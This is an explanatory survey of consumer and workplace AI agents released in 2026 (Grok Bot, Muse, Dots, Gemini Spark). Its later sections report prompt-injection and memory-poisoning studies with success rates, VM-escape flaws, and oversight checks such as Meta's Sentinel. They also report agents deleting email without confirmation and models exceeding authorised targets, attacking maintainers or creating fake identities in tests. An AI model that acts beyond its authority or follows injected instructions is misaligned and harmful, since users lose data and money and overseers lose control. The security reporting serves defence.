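SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) describes typical jobs, such as a sales bot that researches possible customers and drafts a personal message to each one for the user to approve. Users can also ask a bot to follow along while they do a task, so that it can do the task alone next time. Mariner had a similar feature in 2025.

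Users can put several bots in a group chat, where a research bot might pass its findings straight to a writing bot. The user doesn't have to copy text between them, but a mistake in the research can end up in the draft before any person has seen it.

Grok Bot began as an internal prototype, and SpaceXAI reports that teams across the company adopted it for sales, marketing, office operations and fixing bugs. The website of Cursor, a coding tool, hosts the Mac download and handles sales enquiries, so Grok Bot may draw heavily on Cursor. If so, it grew out of software for programmers, as Claude Cowork and Spark did.

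SpaceXAI launched the beta on desktop computers and iPhones for subscribers to certain Grok and Cursor plans. Ten days later it added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and all of Cursor's team plans, and later the basic SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans. The bots have their own usage allowance, so a long job doesn't use up the subscriber's allowance for chatting or coding.

By August 30, Grok Bot could work inside X, for example by summarising a user's bookmarks (GadgetBond, *Grok Bot now works with X*, 2026). A version for large companies followed days later, with controls over network access and records for auditors (GadgetBond, *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers*, 2026). By November, Parvez (2026) was warning readers in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing* that they would first have to work out a "jumble of subscription plans".

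That expansion was expensive. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) cites a November 3 Fortune report that Musk had called Grok Bot's costs unsustainably high. Each bot makes its own model calls, so running several at once multiplies the cost.

### Instinct and Town

People were also talking about personal assistants from two start-ups before Meta and OpenAI launched theirs. Siegler recalls that Instinct and Town were "getting some early love" around September 1, mainly from venture capitalists on social media. Town soon dropped out of most coverage, but in December Forlini still named Instinct alongside Muse as a rival to Dots.

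Investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence that Instinct had many ordinary users, because investors try new products as part of their work and sometimes have a financial interest in praising them. But journalists repeatedly named Instinct alongside Meta and OpenAI, which suggests that they considered it competitive. Siegler speculated that Apple might buy Instinct to make up for Siri's shortcomings.

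### Muse

Meta launched Muse on September 8 for adults in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone". Spark was already available in far more countries but cost about $20 a month. Meta said Muse would be free for most of what people need, with subscriptions for heavier users.

People talk to Muse in its own app, on its website or in WhatsApp. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on a user's behalf, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's examples include selling a car for more money and lowering a bill. Muse also makes unprompted suggestions. It might turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, or remember a friend's dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

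These suggestions address a problem that hurt earlier agents, including ChatGPT agent. Siegler argues that people often don't know where to start when they face a blank page and an assistant that can do almost anything. An assistant that sends the first message gives them a place to begin. He also thinks the familiar look of a messaging app will get people to try these products, but that they will keep using them only if the products remain useful, for example by saving them money.

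#### How Muse works

Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser, storage and enough computing power to run code. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that the machine has two separate parts. One part contains Muse's harness, the user's files and any programs that Muse writes. Meta engineers call the harness Hatch, which was also the product's internal name. The other part holds the user's passwords and a second agent, the Sentinel, which Muse can't override.

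When Muse sends an email, the harness prepares the request without access to the mail account's password. The request goes to the Sentinel, which decides whether to allow it and asks the user for permission when necessary. Muse can use the stored login only through this process. Anthropic had already separated login tokens from its hosted agents' code, and Meta applied the same idea to a consumer product.

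The language model runs outside the user's virtual machine, which sends it the text needed for each step, so some private data still leaves the machine. Meta promised to release a version called Muse Confidential VM later in the year that would encrypt the machine with a key only the user holds. It also promised not to share conversations or data on the machine with its advertising systems.

At launch, Muse ran on a model called Muse Spark, which has no connection to Gemini Spark. Sheasha writes that Meta trained the model for what agents do most: calling tools through typed commands, following instructions over long tasks and coordinating several agents. Meta called it the company's most capable model. Siegler didn't consider it a true frontier model and was impressed that Muse was so good without one. Meta released a stronger model, Wonder, in mid-October, and Siegler expected Muse to improve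 quickly as a result.

#### What Muse can reach

Muse has ready-made connections to Facebook and Instagram, and to email and other outside services, including some for cars and homes. For each of these, Meta's engineers worked with the service's programming interface and wrote detailed instructions for the model. Muse can also write its own connection to any service that has a programming interface or accepts typed commands. Spark users can add services too, through custom MCP apps, but they have to find the address of an existing server.

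Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number so that the shop never receives the real one. Purchases can also come with free cover for lost or damaged goods. Google added a similar single-use number to its own agent ten weeks later, in November.

Neither arrangement helps if the shop refuses to deal with agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, saying the agent didn't identify itself properly, and was working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Muse also had some embarrassing failures in its first weeks, including giving a user's home address to a stranger.

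#### How popular Muse became

Muse started modestly. According to *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026), it had about 83,000 downloads on American iPhones by September 11 and ranked second in Apple's App Store. A month after launch, it ranked first. Siegler notes that Sora, OpenAI's video app, had held first place for only a few days.

The best estimate of Muse's downloads comes from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports its estimate for the first 40 days and adds that only 11 other apps had ever passed 10 million American downloads so quickly. That is an average of 255,000 a day, so most of the growth must have come after the first few days.

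Advertising probably explains a good part of it. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took up 23% of Meta's own advertising spending in September and 39% in the first weeks of October. Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands by how often people saw its ads. A company with less money and no social networks of its own couldn't have bought attention on that scale. But advertising can only persuade people to install an app, so what they did after installing it is more informative.

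According to Sensor Tower, 30% of Muse's users were still using the app a week after installing it. If that rate held for everyone who downloaded it, that would be about three million people. Many free apps lose most of their new users within days, so this may be a respectable result, especially for an app that so many people installed because of an advertisement. But a week is too short to show that people depend on Muse, since ChatGPT agent's decline took several months.

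### The rebuilt Siri

Apple's revamped assistant, Siri AI, arrived during these launches. Siegler thought it was better than the old Siri but "no Muse or Dots". Fried also judged that Apple's AI wasn't yet at the agent stage, but she included it in her survey of the competition because Siri is so prominent on the iPhone.

Siri comes installed on nearly all Apple devices, so Apple doesn't need to persuade anyone to download it. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz considers Apple the dark horse of the competition for this reason, and Siegler found it hard to disagree. But Siri had been on people's phones for many years without becoming an assistant that could run their errands. In autumn 2026, Apple still didn't have a better agent to offer Siri's large audience.

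### Dots

OpenAI announced Dots at DevDay, its annual developer conference, on September 29. A dot is an always-on agent inside ChatGPT, and each user could have one at first. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that every dot has its own cloud computer, which its owner can open at any time to watch the dot work. With permission, the dot can also work on the owner's laptop.

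At launch, Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. The day before, OpenAI had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because testing had raised concerns about unauthorised actions. Plugins let a dot connect to more than 4,000 apps, about a hundred times as many as the Gemini app could in mid-October. That ratio somewhat overstates OpenAI's advantage, because most people use only a few apps and Google's connections include Gmail and Calendar, two of the most useful.

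Users can type to their dot or call it in ChatGPT, or reach it in Slack and Microsoft Teams. The dot keeps track of work across these apps, so someone can start a project in ChatGPT and hand it to colleagues in Slack without explaining it again. OpenAI promised to add texting later, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026).

When a dot has no assigned task, it can look for useful work, which OpenAI calls proactive research. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed the omission while looking through his apps, prepared an invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. The dot had only read access during the search. Actions that affect a user's accounts or share information must pass a separate automatic check, and purchases need the user's approval.

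OpenClaw's heartbeat also starts an agent without a message from its owner, but the owner writes that agent's checklist, while a dot has to decide what might be worth doing. This makes a dot easier to set up but more expensive to run, since the model may have to read a lot of material to find one forgotten invoice.

OpenAI released Dots first to subscribers on ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, and on Business Premium. Large organisations could try a beta if their administrators turned it on. Fried described the first users as high-end subscribers, mostly developers. In *Dots opens up*, Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026) that he had started with Pro because Dots needed a lot of computing power and a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use Dots.

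OpenAI also seems to have had little computing power to spare. At the same event where it introduced a demanding new feature, it lowered usage limits for new customers on the $200 Pro plan, though existing customers could keep their old limits for a time.

OpenAI's staff were using the agents too. Riley writes that when someone reports a bug in the company's Slack, a dot starts investigating immediately. According to Ortiz, Samir Ahmed led the work on Dots, so its leader wasn't Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw.

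#### From $100 to $20

In early November, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told Fortune that Dots were "compute-heavy" and that OpenAI would need a breakthrough in efficiency to bring them to most users. OpenAI announced such a breakthrough a month later. On December 2 it gave Dots to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan, after testing them with some of these subscribers in November.

OpenAI had lowered the cost in two ways. It began sending different tasks to different models, so simple errands no longer needed GPT-6 Astra, and it released new models that use fewer tokens for the same work. Forlini reports that, according to OpenAI, one of these models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about one seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

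A sevenfold saving would more than cover a fivefold cut in the minimum price, if OpenAI sent most tasks to the cheaper model. But the figure comes from LifeVal, a test that OpenAI designed, and a subscription also pays for everything else in ChatGPT. Subscribers to Plus got Dots at no extra charge, so OpenAI gained no revenue from those who already paid. It may hope that Dots will attract new subscribers or stop existing ones from leaving.

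OpenAI took this on even though, according to reports that Forlini cites, it expected to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026 and was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. This suggests that its managers either trusted the efficiency figures or thought it too risky to leave the market to Muse and a free Spark.

The December release also brought Dots to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are more domestic than those from September. A dot might notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and request a refund once the owner approves. Dots were now on by default for large companies, whose administrators had to enable them in September.

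American subscribers could now approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. A dot could also sign in to websites with saved passwords, which removed one of the most common obstacles for an agent in a cloud browser. OpenAI planned to give Dots their own email addresses so people could copy them on emails, and was working on letting them help during live meetings, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

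### Google's agent for work

On October 8, nine days after the launch of Dots, Google Cloud introduced the Gemini agent, a "single, universal agent" for workplaces. Google had used almost the same name for the consumer product that became Spark. The similar names made Google's product range harder to follow, and Siegler titled one newsletter item "Google Announces Their 16th Agent and 12th Gemini".

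An employee gives the agent an objective, and it plans the steps, does the work and returns the result to the program the employee already uses. The American Bazaar's *Google launches Gemini agent as AI giants race to build autonomous workers* (2026) lists Gmail, Sheets, Slides, Chat, Calendar, Slack and Microsoft 365 among the apps the agent can use. The agent runs in Google's cloud and can keep working for hours or days after the employee has left. People can use it on the web, on phones, and on Windows and Mac computers.

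For a large assignment, the Gemini agent creates temporary sub-agents, which can work on separate parts at the same time or one after another. The main agent then combines their results. In May, Google had promised custom sub-agents for Spark, but companies got a version of the feature before ordinary subscribers did.

The agent can also choose between Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models for each task, which Google says is meant to improve results and lower costs. OpenAI cut the cost of Dots in a similar way a month later, but using only its own models.

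A business can separately set up "coworker agents", which are digital members of a team. Each has its own email address and identity, and can use the information that the business provides. Some reports gave the mistaken impression that the agent itself has an email address. *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026), for example, said that the agents would "even get their own Gmail account".

If Spark sends an email from its user's Gmail, the message comes from the user. A coworker agent has its own account and can send the same message under its own name, so colleagues know an agent sent it. The organisation can also close that account without locking anyone else out. A coworker agent isn't strictly a personal agent, because it works for an organisation rather than one person.

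OpenAI had previewed very similar specialist agents at DevDay. Each also has its own identity and login details, and does one defined job. OpenAI tested them on its own purchasing and invoices, and its engineers help the first customers decide what each agent is responsible for. Google took a broader approach, with versions for finance and law already in preview and others planned for government, health care and retail.

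Google can sell the new agent to a large group of existing customers. It reports that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use Gemini Enterprise, and that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year. These figures cover Google's earlier AI products and don't measure use of the new agent.

### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft released a Copilot "super app" by mid-October, with an agent called Autopilot. Siegler liked the name but wondered whether Microsoft's strength in offices would help it with consumers. He also raised the possibility that employees might bring their own AI assistants to work, which could let Muse or Dots weaken Microsoft where it is strongest.

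Microsoft also had a way to profit from other firms' agents. It was working with OpenAI to let customers manage OpenAI's specialist agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for controlling agents and their access. An employer that used agents from several companies would need one place to set the agents' permissions, and Microsoft already managed many employers' accounts.

Anthropic had no obvious equivalent to Muse or Dots. In mid-October, Siegler wondered whether the company expected Claude Code and Cowork to become a personal assistant. Its models still reached office workers through Google's agent, so Anthropic could earn money from a competitor's product without attracting those users itself.

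### Consumers first or professionals first

Meta made its agent free, put it in WhatsApp and advertised it heavily, while OpenAI released its agent, Dots, to people who paid at least $100 a month. Capelouto saw Dots as a bet that OpenAI could turn its chatbot's huge consumer audience into a lead in agents, but almost none of those consumers could use Dots for the first nine weeks.

Each approach had drawbacks. Meta had to pay for computing for millions of people who might never subscribe, and it exposed beginners to an agent that still made mistakes. OpenAI kept its costs down and heard from users who could describe faults precisely. But developers who pay $100 a month use software in unusual ways, and OpenAI may have learned little from their feedback about families who want help with a school calendar. OpenAI's November test with Plus subscribers was a sensible way to correct this.

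Google offered two separate agents. Spark, like Dots, started at $100 a month, but it became free in November. The agent for work was available to companies from the start. Separating them lets Google give employers the controls they need without making households learn them, but Google also has to build and explain two agents that do many of the same things. Someone who uses Gmail at home and at work could have a Google agent in each account, with different features and rules.

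Siegler complained in October that Google should have been the one to build Muse and that Spark was "just not breaking through in the same way". Spark cost $20, while Muse was free and Meta was advertising it heavily, so the difference in attention is weak evidence of which agent was better. A month later, Google removed the price difference in six countries.

By December the three companies' offerings had become more alike. Meta had connected Muse to tools for small businesses on the day OpenAI announced Dots. OpenAI had cut its price to $20, and Google offered a free agent. The table compares the main agents as they stood in early December, or at launch where nothing later is known. It leaves out Siri because Siri wasn't yet an agent of this kind.

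| Agent and launch date | Who can use it, and price | Where it runs, and model | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark, now Tasks in Gemini (May 19) | Free in six countries, paid plans in many more | Google's cloud. Free version uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google's apps, outside apps through MCP, websites, phone calls in the US |
| Grok Bot (August 11) | Subscribers to SuperGrok and Cursor plans, and large companies | One cloud computer shared by a user's bots | Apps and websites it can sign in to, including X |
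| Muse (September 8) | US adults, free for most uses | One virtual machine per user. Muse Spark at launch | Email, Facebook, Instagram, websites, and connections it writes itself |
| Dots (September 29) | ChatGPT subscribers worldwide, from $20 a month | One cloud computer per agent. GPT-6 Astra at launch, cheaper models for some tasks since November | More than 4,000 apps, websites, and the user's laptop with permission |
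| Gemini agent for work (October 8) | Companies that use Google Cloud | Google's cloud. Gemini or Claude models | Google's office apps, Slack, Microsoft 365 and company systems |

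## Errors, manipulation and user control in personal agents

A personal agent can act on its own wrong answer, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. By December 2026 the leading agents could send email, spend money and sign in to websites. An agent may make a mistake, such as ordering the same thing twice, or go further than its user wanted. A stranger may also take control of it through prompt injection. Anthropic and OpenAI have made injection much less likely to succeed, but nobody has eliminated it, and every company still relies on users to supervise their agents.

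### Why agents are harder to secure than chatbots

An agent that manages email receives text from strangers, can read private messages and can send messages of its own. An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three, to get instructions to the agent, reach the data and send it out.

Meta's engineers turned this into a design principle, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent working without human supervision should be able to do at most two of three things: read text from untrusted sources, access private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. Meta's post, which Docs.rs' *rho-cli 0.1.28* reproduces, gives the example of an email bot that an attacker could use to leak private messages or send fraudulent ones to the victim's friends. The rule limits the damage even if the model fails to recognise the attack.

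The agent that tracked replies to a family reunion followed this rule as long as it could only write drafts. Connecting Gmail, a browser and Google Pay to Gemini Spark gives it all three abilities, so the rule calls for a person's approval. The rule protects less against ordinary mistakes, since an agent that never reads a stranger's text can still delete the wrong folder.

### Mistakes and overreach

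In April 2026 the AI safety start-up Andon Labs gave an agent running on Gemini a budget of $21,000 and a café in Stockholm to manage. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000, including some setup costs, and taken in $5,700.

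Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the agent, which nobody had attacked, lost track of its earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context window. A household agent could buy a second set of train tickets for the same reason.

The best-known OpenClaw accident involved Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. In February she gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages without asking. She wrote on X that the harness had condensed a long conversation and lost her instruction, and that she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes the losses as files on her Mac, but Yue's posts were about her inbox. A rule in the prompt works only while it remains in the model's context. If Yue's mail connection had not allowed deletion, the agent could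 not have deleted her messages even after losing the instruction.

Models also differ in how readily they overreach. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, against 0% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that Dots used at launch. But a perfect score on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. Socket, a security company, points out that in independent evaluations Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. Both results come from hacking tests, so neither is a good estimate of how often a dot would overstep while booking a table.

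### OpenClaw's exposed installations and harmful skills

Many of OpenClaw's early problems came from how people installed it. At the end of January 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone online could reach. Many probably still required a password or token, but they depended entirely on that protection, so a flaw in OpenClaw's sign-in could expose thousands of owners at once.

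Skills were a more direct danger because owners installed them deliberately, so attackers didn't have to sneak instructions past the agent. In early February, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's sharing site, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious.

### Controlled tests of OpenClaw

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports more than 1,200 rounds of simulated attacks on OpenClaw and five related products, about 200 for each. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenClaw. The rates for the other products ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw. Attempts to gather information about the system usually worked, while attempts to steal data or cause damage worked less often. The threefold gap between such similar products suggests that the choice of model and settings matters a great deal.

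*LivePI* (2026) looks more closely at prompt injection. The researchers installed OpenClaw on a rented server, as an ordinary owner might, and planted instructions in material the agent would read. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text changed the agent's behavior and the attacker's goal was met in full. The table gives the attack success rates for five models.

| Model running OpenClaw | All attacks | Email (50 tests) | Group chat (15 tests) |
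|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 2% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 12% | 100% |

The success rate of email attacks varied tenfold between models, but all 15 group chat attacks worked on every model, though 15 is a small sample. Possibly, because owners also give instructions through chat, the agent has less reason to treat chat messages as coming from outsiders. The overall percentages correspond to 169 tests per model. If that is the total, group chats account for 15 of the 18 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.6, and an owner could avoid most of the measured risk by keeping the agent out of them.

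All five models are now out of date. The Gemini result also doesn't measure Spark, which started on a newer model and has a different harness.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) examines attacks on an agent's memory and divides them into two phases. First the agent saves the attacker's text in one of its persistent files, and then it acts on that text. The overall success rate is the product of the rates for each phase, so an attack succeeds 20% of the time against an agent that saves 40% of the false notes it meets and acts on half of those. In some tests the researchers put the false note in the file themselves, which let them measure the second phase separately.

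*From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) also tests whether an attacker can extract or rewrite what OpenClaw remembers. A false memory lasts beyond the session that created it, so when the agent later does something harmful, the user may have forgotten the email that caused it. OpenClaw users can at least open the memory file and look for notes they don't recognise.

These results cover only part of the danger. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a research survey, finds that most studies examine one kind of attack or one component, and few follow an agent through its whole lifecycle. It also notes that restricting which tools an agent can use, a common defence, can make the agent less useful.

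### Security flaws in Muse, Gemini and Dots

Muse had the most reported flaws of the hosted agents. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, describes several that Meta's engineers found shortly before the September launch. At least one could have let a user break out of their virtual machine and access Meta's internal databases. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg, and staff worked nights and weekends to fix it.

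A source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. Koebler added that a security push before a major launch isn't unusual. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private". The company offers $300,000 to anyone who reports a way to escape the virtual machine.

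More findings followed:

- On September 22, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, reported a flaw that Meta had not yet fixed or commented on.
- Days later Meta prepared a clearer safety warning after an outside researcher reported a flaw that could give an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).
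- In October the security company Claroc found more than 6,800 links that Muse had created for sharing pages. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, writes that the chats behind them included loan applications and bank transactions. Meta said it had turned the feature off.
- In November researchers found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported.

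The sharing links were an ordinary web security failure that could be exploited without manipulating the model. Such a mistake matters more in an agent because one conversation can include details about a person's bank, employer and family. More researchers were probably looking for flaws in Muse than in its rivals, because it was the most popular new agent and carried a large reward, so the length of the list doesn't prove that Muse is less secure.

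*Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that the security company SafeBreach had manipulated the Gemini assistant on Android through hostile text in phone notifications. Users could think they were answering a harmless question while Gemini took their answer as consent to something else. SafeBreach told Google in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk that November by improving its content filters, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (IT之家, 2026). The fix came before Spark's launch, but the finding shows that an attacker can target user approval, the safeguard Spark depends on most.

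Some Google users fear that one AI mistake could lose them 20 years of email, as *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* (Collins, 2026) reported in December. Anger over bans from Antigravity, the platform that also supplies Spark's harness, had led Google to rewrite its terms of service. People who use a start-up's agent risk losing their account with the start-up, but Spark's users may also risk their email, because Google provides both.

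The main new risk for Dots came in December, when owners could begin approving logins with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that with the password manager 1Password, OpenAI's model never receives the password. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover many later actions, and an attacker who hijacked the dot during that time wouldn't need the password.

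### What agents learn and keep about people

MK describes an OpenClaw agent run by Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru. One part scans his groceries and tracks their expiry dates, another summarises the previous day's email, and a third turns on his computer and vacuums particular rooms. None of these jobs is especially sensitive on its own, but together they reveal what he eats, who writes to him and how his home is laid out.

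Hosted agents collect similar information about many more people. By default, Meta can use what people ask its models, though Axios notes that users can turn this off. Dots has a setting that controls whether OpenAI trains its models on a user's work.

Turning off Spark deletes the data from its remote browser and remote computer, but not past tasks, conversations or the files it created. Users have to delete those separately.

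An agent can also store information about people who have never used one. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add details about their friends, family and contacts to Muse's memory. Even the dietary restrictions Muse remembers for a dinner party can reveal a friend's illness or religion. The friend told the host, not Meta, and has no obvious way to see or correct what Muse has stored.

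### Spark's safeguards and warnings

Google's first safeguard is letting users choose which apps to connect. Spark can't search Gmail or Drive until the user connects Google Workspace to Gemini, so someone who wants only a news digest can keep Spark from searching their mail. Once Workspace is connected, though, Spark has access to both private data and messages from strangers in Gmail.

Google also designed Spark to ask before it sends messages, changes the user's data, makes purchases or submits web forms. One exception is Google Tasks, the to-do list app, where Google says Spark can change or delete private items in bulk without asking. Losing reminders is less serious than losing email, but they can still be hard to recover.

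Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark browses on a device, and Spark asks again before each web task. It shows a plan that includes the proposed sites, and Google restricts Spark to sites and actions relevant to the task.

In December 2025, Google described its security design for agents in Chrome. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the first proposes and can block it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions hidden on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also keeps separate lists of the sites an agent may read and the sites where it may click or type. An attacker who hijacked the agent on a recipe site would have trouble making it act on the user's bank site. The lists help less when the attack arrives on the site where the agent has to work, as it does in email.

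Users can pause a schedule from Spark's task panel. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel stops Spark from browsing there, but Spark may continue the task in its remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, users must press a different Stop button in Spark's text box. Someone alarmed by what the agent is doing could easily press the wrong button.

Google calls Spark "an experimental feature in early development" and says its safeguards don't guarantee protection. It describes active supervision as the most important safeguard. Spark may give websites a user's name, contact details, files and preferences. In May, 9to5Google found a stronger warning in the app, which said Spark might share information or "make purchases without asking".

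Google tells users to be extra watchful when Spark uses connected apps such as Gmail, but this advice is hard to follow because working in those apps is Spark's main purpose. Google also advertises Spark as an agent that works while people are away from their devices, when they can't supervise it.

### Permission to spend money

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in September 2025, records a user's permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. If the user is present for the purchase, the mandate covers a specific basket of goods and its price. If the agent will buy something later, the user signs a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as the product and a maximum price. The shop and the payment company can check the signature to detect any change to the terms.

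A price limit caps the loss from both mistakes and attacks. It doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right thing.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used an access token that the user approved weeks earlier, and the shop can't see that today's instruction was narrower.

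Luitel wants the provider to translate each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and to have the user approve those limits before the agent starts. A mandate partly does this, but only for payments that go through the protocol. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would generally require agents to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence that links the agent, the shop and the payment service.

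Card companies are also promoting their own methods, including Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and American Express's ACE, according to Forkast, which reports that 75% of users are uncomfortable with agents handling their money.

### How often an agent should ask

More confirmation steps don't always make an agent safer. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively. Each request also takes time, and booking a restaurant through an agent that asks twenty questions is slower than booking it by hand.

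The best evidence of how people respond to permission requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of them. That may be reasonable, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But if so, a user who checks every request will rarely find a problem, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

Anthropic's earlier research on agent use found that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every step. This can work for a programmer at a screen, but nobody is there to interrupt an agent that runs overnight. Programmers may also recognise a dangerous command more easily than most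 people would recognise a dangerous email.

Companies now use software to decide which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic built a classifier that approves routine actions and blocks risky ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. That is a significant failure rate, though a tired user might miss more. Muse's Sentinel and the automatic check on Dots do a similar job. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that users can write.

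Narrow permissions can reduce how often an agent asks for approval without letting it do whatever it wants. Muse's users can let it read from a service but not change anything there, or limit a permission to one task, one purchase or a period of time. A parent could let an agent add events to the family calendar until the end of term. The agent wouldn't need to ask about each school concert, but it would still have to ask before emailing the school.

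### The latest injection rates

Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks varied widely with the setting, according to Anthropic's figures. VentureBeat reports that the model, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

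If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.822¹² ≈ 0.905). The actual success rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, so some situations must be much easier to exploit than others. More attempts help attackers mainly in the easier situations.

By May, Anthropic's safeguards had improved considerably. VentureBeat reported that in browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Most of that protection came from safeguards added around the model, so someone who uses the same model in a home-built agent may not get it.

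OpenAI distinguishes attacks that a user types into the chat from those hidden in outside material, which are the greater concern for a personal agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of hidden ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of hidden attacks, so 2.87% succeeded.

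These gains come partly from training. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from its released models so that criminals can't use it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one class of direct attack GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also described several of its tests for hidden attacks as "saturated" because its latest model scored above 97% on them.

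An attack success rate of about 3% still matters for a product with millions of users. An attacker who sent the same email to 10,000 agents and succeeded 2.87% of the time would hijack 287 of them. Real attacks may succeed more or less often than those in OpenAI's tests, and other safeguards might stop some of the hijacked agents from doing damage.

Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable rate for Spark, so people choosing between Spark, Muse and Dots can't compare how well the agents resist prompt injection. Even the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are hard to compare, because they come from different tests.

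## What gives a company an advantage in personal agents

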